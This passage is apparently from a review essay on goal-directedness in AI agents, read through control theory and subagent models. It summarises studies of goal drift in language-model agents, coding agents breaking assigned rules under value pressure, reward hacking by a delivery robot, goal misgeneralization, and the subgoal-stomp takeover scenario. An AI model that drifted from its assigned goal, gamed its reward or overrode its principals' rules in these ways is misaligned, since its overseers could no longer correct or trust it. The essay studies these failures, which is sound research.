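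| The person's answers to its questions | Asks whether they are hungry, or how the diet is going | Its choice of question gives one subagent more say than another |
| The whole mind, including how it settles its conflicts | Simulates the person making the decision | With more computing power, some simulated subagents may gain influence over others |
| Whatever the person wants it to try to do | Works out what "wants" should mean for this person | There may be more than one consistent answer |

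The second possibility is probably the most relevant for today's assistants, which often ask users to clarify a request. If a user is undecided, the wording of the question may determine their answer, even though asking seems respectful.

Kulveit also worries that if the part of a person that does the talking mainly keeps track of social rules and justifies the person's behaviour, an AI system that learns only from what people say may learn society's norms more than their own values. He suggests that if someone copied a person's subagents into a machine and then trained it to be more consistent, one subagent might take over and eliminate the rest. This would be an extreme case of what Ngo calls value systematization. But Kulveit expects subagents to agree on many basics, such as not dying horribly.

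A critic in the comments accepted most of these concerns but denied that they depend on predictive processing. Some versions of active inference can reproduce the choices of an expected utility maximizer exactly, so the theory doesn't by itself imply a divided mind. The critic also thought that aligning an AI system with a collection of subagents would not be too hard, given a fair way to divide utility among them. But such a way is not easy to find if the subagents can exaggerate.

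Kulveit replied that he was 95% confident in predictive processing as an account of perception, 60% in active inference as a basic design principle, and 80% in competing subagents. By rating subagents above active inference, he largely conceded the critic's point.

He also suggested that active inference makes people inclined to prove their own models right, even when doing so harms them. The critic thought this could equally be a social habit and proposed testing it on animals that don't live in groups. An experimenter would use false feedback to make an animal believe it was doing worse at a task than it was, then correct the feedback. If the animal briefly went back to the worse result it had believed in, that would support Kulveit's version of the theory. An animal that only wanted to succeed would carry on from its actual position, although the critic noted that habit or reduced effort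 could confound the result.

### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a conversation with the AI model Claude, Kulveit calls for a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. He compares the present to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood a good deal about conflict but had no common mathematics for it. He wants the theory to represent a company and its employees as the same kind of object. Each level should be able to have its own beliefs, and goals about other levels, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Ideally, the theory could also express what it means for a person to be kind to their own conflicting desires.

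Kulveit counts a group as an agent if treating it as one helps predict what it does. An ant colony probably passes this test, and a random crowd probably doesn't. The florist's two heat pumps pass too easily, because together they behave like one thermostat set to 15 degrees, a goal that neither has.

*Structured Active Inference (Extended Abstract)* (2024) sketches one way to meet the first requirement. A manager and the agents below it are all active inference agents. The manager's outputs feed into the lower-level agents' models of their surroundings, and those agents' predicted observations feed back into the manager's model. This describes how to connect the levels, but it isn't enough to determine when the combination has a goal of its own.

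A reviewer of Kulveit's dialogue proposed that an agent's decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best choice. Suppose two agents can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose the coin toss. Both could have a good reason if they are playing matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each believes the other can foresee a choice of heads or tails, each would expect to lose with either one but to win half the time by tossing the coin.

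As a pair, however, they show no intent. Their two tosses produce heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails with equal probability. Whatever utilities we give these results, their average can't be higher than the best of them, which the pair could have chosen directly. If both agents choose heads instead, they show intent individually and as a pair, since heads-heads could be the result the pair wants most.

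The reviewer calls this model extremely simplistic, and it covers only a single decision. Still, it shows that a group of agents with goals doesn't necessarily have a goal itself. It also suggests that we could safely ignore a person's subagents when the person as a whole passes the test.

### Are there strategists inside?

The case for coalitional agency is weaker if the subagents don't plan. A commenter who worked in computational neuroscience argues that human subagency is mostly sequential. Goals compete in parallel for a person's attention, but complex planning uses brain systems that can work on only one plan at a time. On this view, a person is one agent that keeps switching goals. Someone who is trying to save money but wants a pizza might order it quickly, before they think about the price. The whole person could be planning this for whichever goal is currently active, even though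 it looks like one goal outwitting another.

Others in the discussion disagreed, describing conflicts about going to bed that felt like several voters competing. Introspection is unlikely to settle this. But goals may not have to plan to act strategically. The brain systems in Alonso and colleagues' model simply take resources until they have enough. Learning could favour a signal that gets results by being too strong, even if nothing in the brain had calculated the advantage.

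Whether learning favours such a signal depends on what it rewards. One commenter on Ngo's theory pointed out that evolution selects whole animals, so an animal's parts succeed or fail together, whereas separate animals can benefit by harming each other. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. HiPER credits a language model's actions according to how well the whole task goes, so a subgoal gains nothing by defeating a more useful one. In a feudal hierarchy, each worker gets its own reward for obeying its manager, so a worker that could influence how the manager measures obedience would have a reason to misreport.

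*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) highlights findings that advanced AI models simulate interactions between several agents and reason more accurately as a result. These findings may not support coalitional agency, because when one model produces every voice and its training rewards only the final answer, the voices have no separate interests. The voices could improve the model's reasoning without being rivals.

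Another critic of Ngo argues that subagents which cooperate closely enough turn into parts of a single machine. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of specialized organisms, but it acts so much like one animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. And simple chess programs play well with one search, one scoring rule and no subagents. Ngo replies that a single framework works when an agent can calculate nearly everything that matters, as a chess program can. Because an agent in the real world can't do this, one subagent's rough sense that a clever plan will fail may be worth considering, even if that subagent can't explain the flaw in the plan's own terms.

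A commenter on Kulveit's dialogue asked whether only the alignment of the agent at the top matters. Kulveit answered that the higher level isn't necessarily more powerful. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, is made up of its members but has much less influence than they do. The question makes more sense for delegated agents, where the manager gives the orders. Even there, a good manager may not be enough. In the sepsis experiment, the most reliable remedy also gave one agent the authority to enforce the manager's safety specification.

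## Tests on language-model agents

When a gust pushes the trolley off its mark, the position loop brings it back once the gust has passed. If a language-model agent holds its goal in the same way, it should also return to that goal after something pushes it off course. If it never returns, either its target has changed or no loop was holding it to that target.

A lasting departure from the goal could have other explanations. Language models learn by continuing text, so an agent may simply be copying the actions that fill its history. If so, a different history should change its behaviour. The agent may also have read an ambiguous prompt differently from the person who wrote it, in which case a clearer prompt should correct the behaviour. Or the surrounding software may have dropped the goal from the text the agent reads, in which case restoring that text should correct it.

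### One quantity, then two

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked language models to keep a quantity near a target level. At each of 100 steps, the model read the current level and answered with how much to add. Random changes also moved the level, lowering it by about 1 unit per step on average. The model earned 1 point for every unit it added. Once the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model also lost 10 points for every unit of error. It could not remove anything, so it could correct an overshoot only by answering 0 and waiting. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task ten times with each of two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

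Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. They made up for the random losses and waited when the level was too high, as a control loop would. With two independent quantities, A and B, they often did well for tens of steps and then drove one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for about 40 steps. It then began adding to B regardless of B's level, and B finished 227 units too high. In another run, its additions to B grew by 5 at a time, with a few interruptions, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99. At step 98, it earned 320 points for adding to B and lost more than 106,000 because B was far above its target.

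In that second run, GPT-4o mini kept regulating A throughout. In the excerpts that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print from the runaway phase, it added to A when A had just fallen below its target, and to B otherwise. A stayed within about 10 units of its target while B climbed to nearly 11,000 units above its own. An experimenter who disturbed only A would have concluded that the model was a good controller.

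The two targets were compatible, so two control loops could have handled A and B as easily as one loop handles one quantity, without the conflict over a single variable in the florist's case. The control model therefore doesn't predict this failure, and imitation explains parts of it better. The additions 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 are what a person would write to continue a number sequence. In another task, the model had to divide up to 10 units per step between two totals and keep them balanced. The second total started 10 units ahead, so the first should have received more. GPT-4o mini instead answered 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, and so on down to 0 and 10, which it repeated to the end. In a third task, it harvested 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4 from a stock that could have supplied 5 at every step.

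Lost information is a less likely cause, because the model saw the rules and the full history at every step and the text was far shorter than the model's limit. The points for adding can't be the whole cause, because the models also earned them when there was only one quantity, and the runaway did not occur then. A later version of *BioBlue* favours copying as the explanation but does not establish why the runaway happens only with several objectives. Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish selected runs rather than failure rates, so we know that such failures recur but not how common they are. Larger models may well do better.

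### A fund under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, set one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Some of the available shares served this goal, and the others served profit. The agent could buy and sell at each step, which represented a quarter of a year. For 30 steps it also received news stories and emails promoting the other goal, but no direct instruction to switch.

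The researchers measured goal drift by comparing each run with one that had no pressure. An agent that invests 90% of its budget in the right shares without pressure, but only 60% under pressure, has a drift score of 0.3. The highest possible score is 1. With a weak prompt, which only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A strong prompt, which stated that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one, significantly reduced drift for every model and both goals.

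Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, although more capable, drifted furthest from the weakly stated profit goal, with scores above 0.9. Ambiguity in the instructions may explain much of this. A manager who is told to make money and then gets messages from investors about pollution could reasonably conclude that pollution matters too.

The emails also differ from disturbances in the control-theory sense. A cold night cools a room but doesn't change the thermostat's set point. An email is more like an attempt to change the set point, because it reaches the agent as text, just as its goal does. Filling the fund with the wrong shares and seeing whether the agent sells them would be closer to testing a disturbance.

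Another part of the experiment came close to this. The system prompt set low emissions as the final goal but told the agent to pursue profit first, for example until the fund was worth more than $5 billion. By then, more than 95% of its holdings were in shares chosen for profit. The agent had to notice that the first phase was over, sell those shares and buy low-emission ones. The researchers scored the next ten steps, and they always used the strong prompt in this part.

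Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of text, though in the hardest conditions it left a few of the old shares unsold. Without the added pressure of emails, Claude 3.5 Haiku also bought almost only the right shares, but it kept more of the old ones the longer the profit phase had lasted, even though the prompt had explicitly told it to sell them. By the logic of the test for the controlled variable, Haiku was controlling where new money went rather than what the fund owned, because a loop that controlled the fund's emissions would have kept selling until the error was gone.

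To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues first replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower for nearly every model, so distance from the system prompt can't be the main cause. Next, they kept the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings. An agent that copied these strings would fail to trade and be scored as drifting. Drift rose with the number of such examples, which supports imitation as a cause. But most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

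They also swapped the models' histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase than from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the wrong shares for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's profit phase. Most of these differences were not significant either, but they suggested an experiment for newer models.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran newer models in the same simulation with profit as the goal. GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps of pressure, while every newer model showed little or no drift. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, and had a newer model take over the fund, with the full history, for ten more steps.

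The table shows the result, along with the results of two further tests. In the first, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. In the second, a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt. The "thinking" versions write out their reasoning before they act.

| Model | After the takeover | After the prompt changed | System prompt against user |
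|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered | Switched goals | Always followed the system prompt |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovered | Switched goals | Always followed the system prompt |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted | Kept the old goal | Next most likely to follow the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifted | Switched goals | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Struggled to recover | Switched goals | Mostly followed the user |
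| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Kept the old goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Struggled to recover | Mostly switched goals | Followed the system prompt more often than the standard version |

The takeover leaves an agent with a fund full of the wrong shares, which a control loop should correct, and a history full of decisions to buy them, which an imitator would repeat. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving one agent the wrong shares with no history, and another the bad history with a corrected fund.

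Several models identified the right goal but still failed to reach it. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions for 32 steps and was then supposed to switch to profit. Ten steps after the switch, a newer model replaced it. Of the newer models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently brought drift back to zero within another ten steps. The others put new money into profitable shares but kept the old low-emission ones, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had kept its old shares in the earlier experiment.

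Ambiguity in the prompt accounts for some of this. Menon and colleagues had made the strong prompt more explicit by telling the agent to use its entire budget, including the shares it already held. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently after a takeover when the prompt included that sentence, but struggled when it didn't. The other models improved only slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse.

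Changing the system prompt tests where an agent's goal is held. For the GPT and Gemini models, the new prompt changed what the agent worked towards, as a new set point would. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on as before, so for them the prompt can't have been the whole set point. Their record of pursuing profit apparently influenced them more than the new prompt did.

In a second simulation, the agent had to order an emergency-room queue with insured patients first, while messages and deaths pushed it to put the sickest first. After a takeover under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable lasting drift. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund. It may also help that an agent can reorder a bad queue without first selling anything.

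### When two instructions compete

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages. Menon and colleagues conclude that how well a model obeys this hierarchy is a poor predictor of how well it resists drift. The GPT models did both well, but Qwen3-235B respected the hierarchy fairly well and still inherited drift. The Gemini models mostly followed the user over the system prompt, yet they resisted direct pressure and adopted a new system prompt without trouble.

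This makes sense because the hierarchy ranks instructions, and a history of bad trades isn't an instruction. An agent can put the system prompt above every message from the user and still copy what it appears to have been doing for the last 30 steps. In the Gemini result, the model may have deliberately obeyed the user's latest request rather than lost track of the goal.

The hierarchy also can't help when both instructions come from the same source. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open-weight models on 1,080 scenarios with mutually exclusive instructions. The models followed the first instruction 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. If each goal had its own gain, the stronger one should prevail wherever it appeared in the text, but much of an instruction's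 strength in these tests came from its position.

An agent could report an impossible request before acting, but these models rarely did. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged or hedged the conflict. Their training may be part of the reason. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) notes that existing training sets for the instruction hierarchy contain no conflicts between two goals, and adds 9,544 examples of them. Small models handled such conflicts badly before this extra training.

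### Reminders and lost instructions

The most explicit attempt to describe drift as a control process comes from Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*. They measured how far a model's probabilities for the next words differed from those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a model that stays on its goal. Call this divergence D. In one task, Llama 3.1 models had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user kept asking for a more casual one. The researchers then fitted a line to the change in D from each turn to the next:

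change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, a high D tends to fall and a low D tends to rise. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force that pulls the model back to an equilibrium at −a/b.

| Model | Reminders of the goal | a | b | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 15.5 | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 15.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 29.2 | −1.43 | 20.4 |
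| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 42.9 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

But a negative b doesn't require a restoring force. Suppose D is random noise around an average m, independent from one turn to the next. The expected value next turn is then m whatever D is now, so the expected change is m − D. That gives a = m and b = −1, which is almost exactly the larger model's result. A loop that removed a third of its error each turn would give b = −0.33.

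The last row is stranger because it implies that the deviation from equilibrium at each turn is 1 + b, or −1.44, times the previous one. Deviations would then switch sign and grow by 44% every turn, so the model would never settle. The conversations lasted only eight turns, so these estimates are probably too rough to reveal any dynamics, but they do suggest that divergence didn't keep growing over that span.

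There is better evidence that reminders help. In simulated customer-service conversations, language models played the customers and received reminders of their goal at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12% for the two Llama models and Qwen 2 7B. Another model rated how well they kept to the goal, and its ratings rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. People can therefore correct drift from outside. But a thermostat doesn't need anyone to repeat its set point, so lost or diluted information explains the benefit of reminders at least as well as a control loop does.

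An agent can lose an instruction entirely when it summarizes earlier text to save space, as agents on long tasks periodically do. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that these summaries tend to drop standing rules, which the agents had reliably obeyed while they could see them. The increase in violations was 8.3 times larger for an organization's own policies than for hard safety norms. Exempting the rules from summarization, which took about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero in the main test.

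In these cases the text was the set point, so deleting it removed the goal, and feedback from the task could not have restored it. The safety norms probably survived better because training had also built them into the network, giving the agent a second source of targets.

### Targets from training

A target from training can also compete with one in the prompt. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule required the agent to export user records without anonymizing them, under an authorized agreement, while comments in the code contained arguments for privacy. In the reverse version, the rule required anonymized records and the comments contained arguments for more useful data. The researchers ran each version ten times, with and without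 the comments.

GPT-5 mini always followed the rule against anonymizing until the comments appeared, then broke it almost every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted strongly towards privacy. In the mirror-image version, both models kept the privacy rule almost perfectly. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way, giving up privacy for more useful data. When a rule put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini was violating it in every run by the ninth request, while Haiku 4.5 kept it.

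Lost information or a general habit of following any instructions in the code should weaken both versions of a rule about equally. The asymmetry therefore suggests that training gave the models a target of their own. However, the two sets of comments may not have been equally persuasive. An agent that responds to a warning about privacy law may also be doing what its developer would want.

Even if these models have a second target, it doesn't behave like a control loop with a fixed gain. Such a loop would constantly push against the rule, like the florist's second heat pump, but Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any rule until it read the comments. Precision in active inference fits better, because a preference can have no effect until something makes it important. But this only describes the behavior after the fact, since nobody used a measured precision to predict when the agent would switch.

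Some violations were probably just failures to apply the rule. When the rule put convenience ahead of security, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it more often over time even without comments, but a second check, which looked for deliberate violations, didn't confirm these.

### Teams with nobody watching the result

Srinivasan and colleagues ran the sepsis experiment, with its manager and eight coders, on five Claude models. The loss of safety was largest for Mythos Preview, at 59 points, followed by about 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models did not consistently make worse teams. In a second task, the agents wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles, and no program could meet the targets for both high readership and low misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest loss on this task, at 3 points, while the other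 models lost 12 to 17.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which an agent that would fix a dangerous fault if it were working alone may leave it to others on a team. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, seen that it missed sepsis cases and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Across all five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did, but adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points.

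This can be described as a missing control loop. Each coder compared its own module with its own subtask, and often no agent compared the whole program with the safety goal. A designated safety lead supplies that loop because it tests the complete system and can change any file. The catch rate was about 26 points higher for teams with a lead than for ordinary teams, and the same three behaviours accounted for roughly three quarters of the gain.

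A published safety specification added about 15 points by itself, but it hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found problems. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious. In control terms, the specification gave the agents a target but no sensor to detect whether they were meeting it. Missing information was only part of the problem, since every coder could read the specification and adding a lead still raised the total gain to about 32 points.

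One result doesn't fit the control-loop account. The researchers also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw. Eight loops with the same target should hold the system to it at least as firmly as one, but this instruction didn't reliably close the gap. Diffusion of responsibility explains this better, because each coder could still leave the checking to the others.

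The explanation is also weaker outside the sepsis task. In the news task, the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference between single agents and teams, and that share was not statistically significant. Agents in ordinary teams noticed harmful results in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task. The researchers observed these behaviours but didn't assign them, so the analysis can't prove that more testing and fixing caused the better results. In a third set of tasks, teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An independent ethics lead raised their ethics scores above those of a single agent.

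*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes adding the missing control loop through a separate agent that learns to detect and correct drift during the task. Drift is harder to catch than errors or repeated actions because it can build up from steps that each look plausible.

A stricter test of either kind of supervisor would be to plant a fault in one module halfway through a task. If the supervisor controls the safety of the whole system, the share of sepsis cases caught should fall and then recover, even if nobody tells the supervisor where the fault is. If it only makes the other agents more careful, the fault should remain.

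## Whether subgoals stay subordinate

Suppose the trolley is 5 metres along its track, heading for the 20-metre mark, when someone moves the mark to 10 metres. With K1 at 0.1, the target speed immediately falls from 1.5 metres per second to 0.5, and the lower loop starts to brake. It can't keep driving the trolley at the old target speed because it has no record of it. In this narrow sense, the lower loop is corrigible toward the higher one.

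An AI agent may not drop a subgoal so easily when the higher goal changes. It might not notice the change, or it might have learned to pursue the subgoal for its own sake.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether web agents follow a request that the user changes partway through. Each of 165 tasks began with a request that was incomplete, mistaken or too detailed. The user's correction arrived when the agent had taken about 60% of the actions it would have taken without one. After the user corrected a mistake, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in more than half of the tasks within about 15 further actions. Most models almost never succeeded without the correction, so the new message must have changed what they were working towards. After the user added a requirement, success within 30 actions ranged from about 23% for Mistral Large 3 to 55% for Opus 4.5.

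An agent can fail here because an old subgoal persisted or because it is bad at web navigation. The messages only supplied information the agent needed, so the experiment measured how well agents adapt, not whether they would resist a change they had some reason to oppose.

### Cakes and kitchens

Some researchers think subgoals are naturally cooperative. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake and who has run out of cocoa powder. This person won't care if the oven melts once the cake is done, but while fetching cocoa they care very much about the oven, the eggs and the milk. The subgoal of getting cocoa comes with an unwritten limit that it shouldn't make the other subgoals much harder.

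The limits get broader in a restaurant. A chef who bakes a cake for the sake of the restaurant doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so the chef avoids wasting any ingredient or damaging any tool that might be useful. Other chefs work there too, so the chef puts the eggs back where the others will look for them, or tells them where the eggs are. Wentworth and Lorell point out that being predictable, keeping others informed and leaving options open sounds a lot like corrigibility.

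Wentworth and Lorell then reinterpret instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want the same resources. In the kitchen these are clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about one cake would grab them, but a chef who treated the cake as a subgoal would leave them free and might even wipe down a counter for someone else. Nearly every goal in the kitchen needs these resources, so protecting them helps nearly everyone. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that an AI may therefore not need a terminal goal. It could treat even its highest goals as instrumental and avoid interfering with subgoals that are useful for almost anything.

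One proposal is to work out mathematically the limits that subproblems place on each other, and to see whether the same limits recur across many problems. Another is to train a system to solve tasks alongside many copies of itself or other systems, and see what happens.

The cocoa argument is sound for a planner that keeps the cake in mind, but it doesn't hold for every subgoal. The robot told only to leave the room picked the nearer door and made the whole trip longer, because nobody had passed the relevant limit down to it. One commenter on the essay distinguishes two ways of supplying such limits. The agent can check each action against the final goal, or it can restrict itself to small, local, reversible changes that rarely do harm. An agent without a final goal has nothing to check against, so it would have to rely on the restrictions. The commenter expects these to be either too weak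 to prevent harm or so strict that the agent can hardly act.

Another commenter suggests internal prices instead. Suppose the kitchen has six eggs left. The cake needs them all and would bring in $12, while omelettes would bring in $18. If eggs are priced at $2.50 each, the omelette chef buys them and the cake chef doesn't, and neither has to know the other's orders. This works if the AI can put a price on everything that matters, but some things would be very hard to price, such as the damage to its reputation when people react unpredictably to its plans. Even a shared final goal doesn't always protect the subgoals beneath it. As a further comment notes, a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation makes every other chef's work impossible for a while.

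The restaurant example also makes cooperation look easier than it is, because all the chefs want the same thing. Two agents with the same terminal goal would have just as much reason to tell each other where the eggs are. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. The argument therefore depends on extending cooperation from colleagues to everyone.

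That step has a serious gap, because the subgoals that nearly every agent shares leave out many of the things people need. A commenter observes that a chef's good habits do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. An AI that protected only what is useful for almost any goal would preserve energy and raw materials but might have no reason to preserve breathable air. Another commenter predicts that such an AI would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply is that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with others' plans, and would make the batteries easy for others to use, but this is reassuring only if the AI takes human plans into account.

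Opponents are a further difficulty. In a war or a police investigation, an agent has to obstruct somebody's subgoals, and it has reasons to hide its plans and seize resources before the other side does. If one agent becomes far more powerful than the rest, the others' goals may no longer constrain it.

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, classifies the proposal as a way of minimizing an AI's impact. He objects that it can't distinguish good advice from manipulation, since both change what people want, as even a plain fact can. An AI could avoid interfering with anyone's plans and still persuade people to change them.

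Dropping the terminal goal altogether creates a more basic problem. Limits rule out actions but don't select one, so an agent with only limits could satisfy them all by doing nothing. One commenter imagines goals arranged in a circle, in which an agent does A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. Such an agent would act, but it would have no reason to prefer A and B to any other activities. One of the essay's defenders in the comments adopts a more modest version of the proposal that avoids this problem. Designers would still have to specify a top goal, but perhaps much less precisely, because the shared limits would make a wide range of top goals tolerable.

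### How a subgoal comes loose

The opposite worry, that subgoals will overrun the goals above them, is older. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) called this a subgoal stomp. In its example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone, including the person who wanted the proof.

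Yudkowsky saw two main ways for this to happen. The AI might not look far enough ahead to notice the harm, or its designers might give it one of their own subgoals as its highest goal. They want the proof for somebody's benefit, but they give the AI only the instruction to find it. The wiki entry *Subgoal Stomp* uses the term more narrowly, for a means that becomes an end. Its example is a person who sets out to get rich in order to live better, and after years of work cares only about the money.

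Habits can have a similar effect. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who asks an AI the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI replies that it is 6:13, because "six" has always been right. He expected a capable AI to treat habits like this as mistakes and guard against them, for instance by recording which goal each shortcut serves so it could drop the shortcut when the goal changed. He also expected harmless errors to give plenty of warning before a catastrophic one.

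This remedy suits an AI whose goals are explicit entries with links between them, but trained networks usually have no such links to inspect. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained in mazes that contained keys and chests, where opening a chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent kept collecting as many keys as it could and only sometimes visited the chests.

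The keys had no value of their own in the intended task, so an agent can come to pursue a subgoal for its own sake even if nobody means to reward it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this task that shows why training may not correct the problem. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that pursues keys for their own sake picks them up a little too early but still opens chests, so it gets almost as much reward as one that collects keys only to open chests. The difference is obvious with 10 keys and 3 chests, when the first agent makes long detours for keys it can't use.

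Language models may pick up such habits from their training text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent that needed a key to get through a locked door fetched the key and reached its goal every time. But in related tests, objects that looked like goals but had no function also influenced it. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The agent could evidently use a subgoal correctly when it needed one and still be influenced by one that served no purpose.

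### Rewarding the means

Training can also reward a subgoal directly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* to show how much damage a small reward of this kind can do. Suppose the florist has a delivery robot. While the robot waits, an order has a 1% chance of coming in at each step. Once the robot has a packed order, it loses 1 point for every step it holds the order. It earns 100 points for delivering the order, then goes back to waiting.

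If the robot always delivers promptly, it waits 100 steps on average, then spends one step with the packed order and one delivering it. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step.

Suppose the designer replaces the 1-point penalty with a 5-point reward, hoping to speed up learning. Delivering promptly then scores 105 points every 102 steps, about 1.03 per step, but holding on to the first order scores 5 at every step. A robot that maximizes this score never delivers anything. Measured by the florist's real interests, it loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result.

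To find the smallest reward b that has this effect, compare the two policies. Holding on is better if

b > (100 + b) / 102

which means that b is greater than 100/101, or just under 1 point. The reward for the subgoal can therefore be a hundredth of the reward for the goal. The robot is so sensitive because deliveries are rare and it can hold a packed order for as long as it likes. If a new order arrived at the first step of every wait, each cycle would take only 3 steps, and b would have to be more than 50.

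A subgoal can also gain its own reward without the designer adding it by hand. Developers often train a reward function on people's choices, and people choose things partly for what they lead to. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues analyse a common method that assumes people judge only the immediate reward. They prove that if people instead compare single steps by their long-run value, the learned reward for each state equals that value, apart from a constant. In the florist's case, a delivery is worth about 99 points more than waiting, and a packed order is worth about 97 more than waiting because a delivery will follow. The learned reward for packing would therefore be almost as high as the one for delivering, and the robot would again keep the order.

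With longer comparisons, the method learns a mixture of immediate reward and long-run value, which can still cause the failure. The theorems refute the idea that rewarding useful steps can only help an agent learn faster, but they cover only this small example and don't show how often real training meets the same conditions.

### Where the top target comes from

If every lower target depends on a higher one, something has to set the highest. Powers proposed that in people and animals, intrinsic variables with inborn set points, such as body temperature, do this. They trigger reorganisation when they stay away from their set points, but they don't send targets to the learned loops. A person can therefore give up a career or a religion, but can't choose to be healthy at a body temperature of 30°C.

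In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo puts identities, which are much more changeable, in the outermost loop. He suggests that people steer by identities such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful", choosing goals and plans that fit them and avoiding evidence against them. When a commenter asked where identities come from, the reply was that people prefer ones that fit those they already have, and that these ultimately trace back to whatever the brain's chemistry rewarded in the past. Still, an established identity can withstand severe punishment, since some people have endured torture without giving theirs up.

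Such a loop has a real weakness, which is that it can change what it senses without fixing the underlying problem. The heating agent with an ice pack on its thermometer controlled the reading, not the room's temperature. Likewise, a person can keep seeing themselves as good without being good, and an AI trained to see itself as helpful could keep doing so without being helpful.

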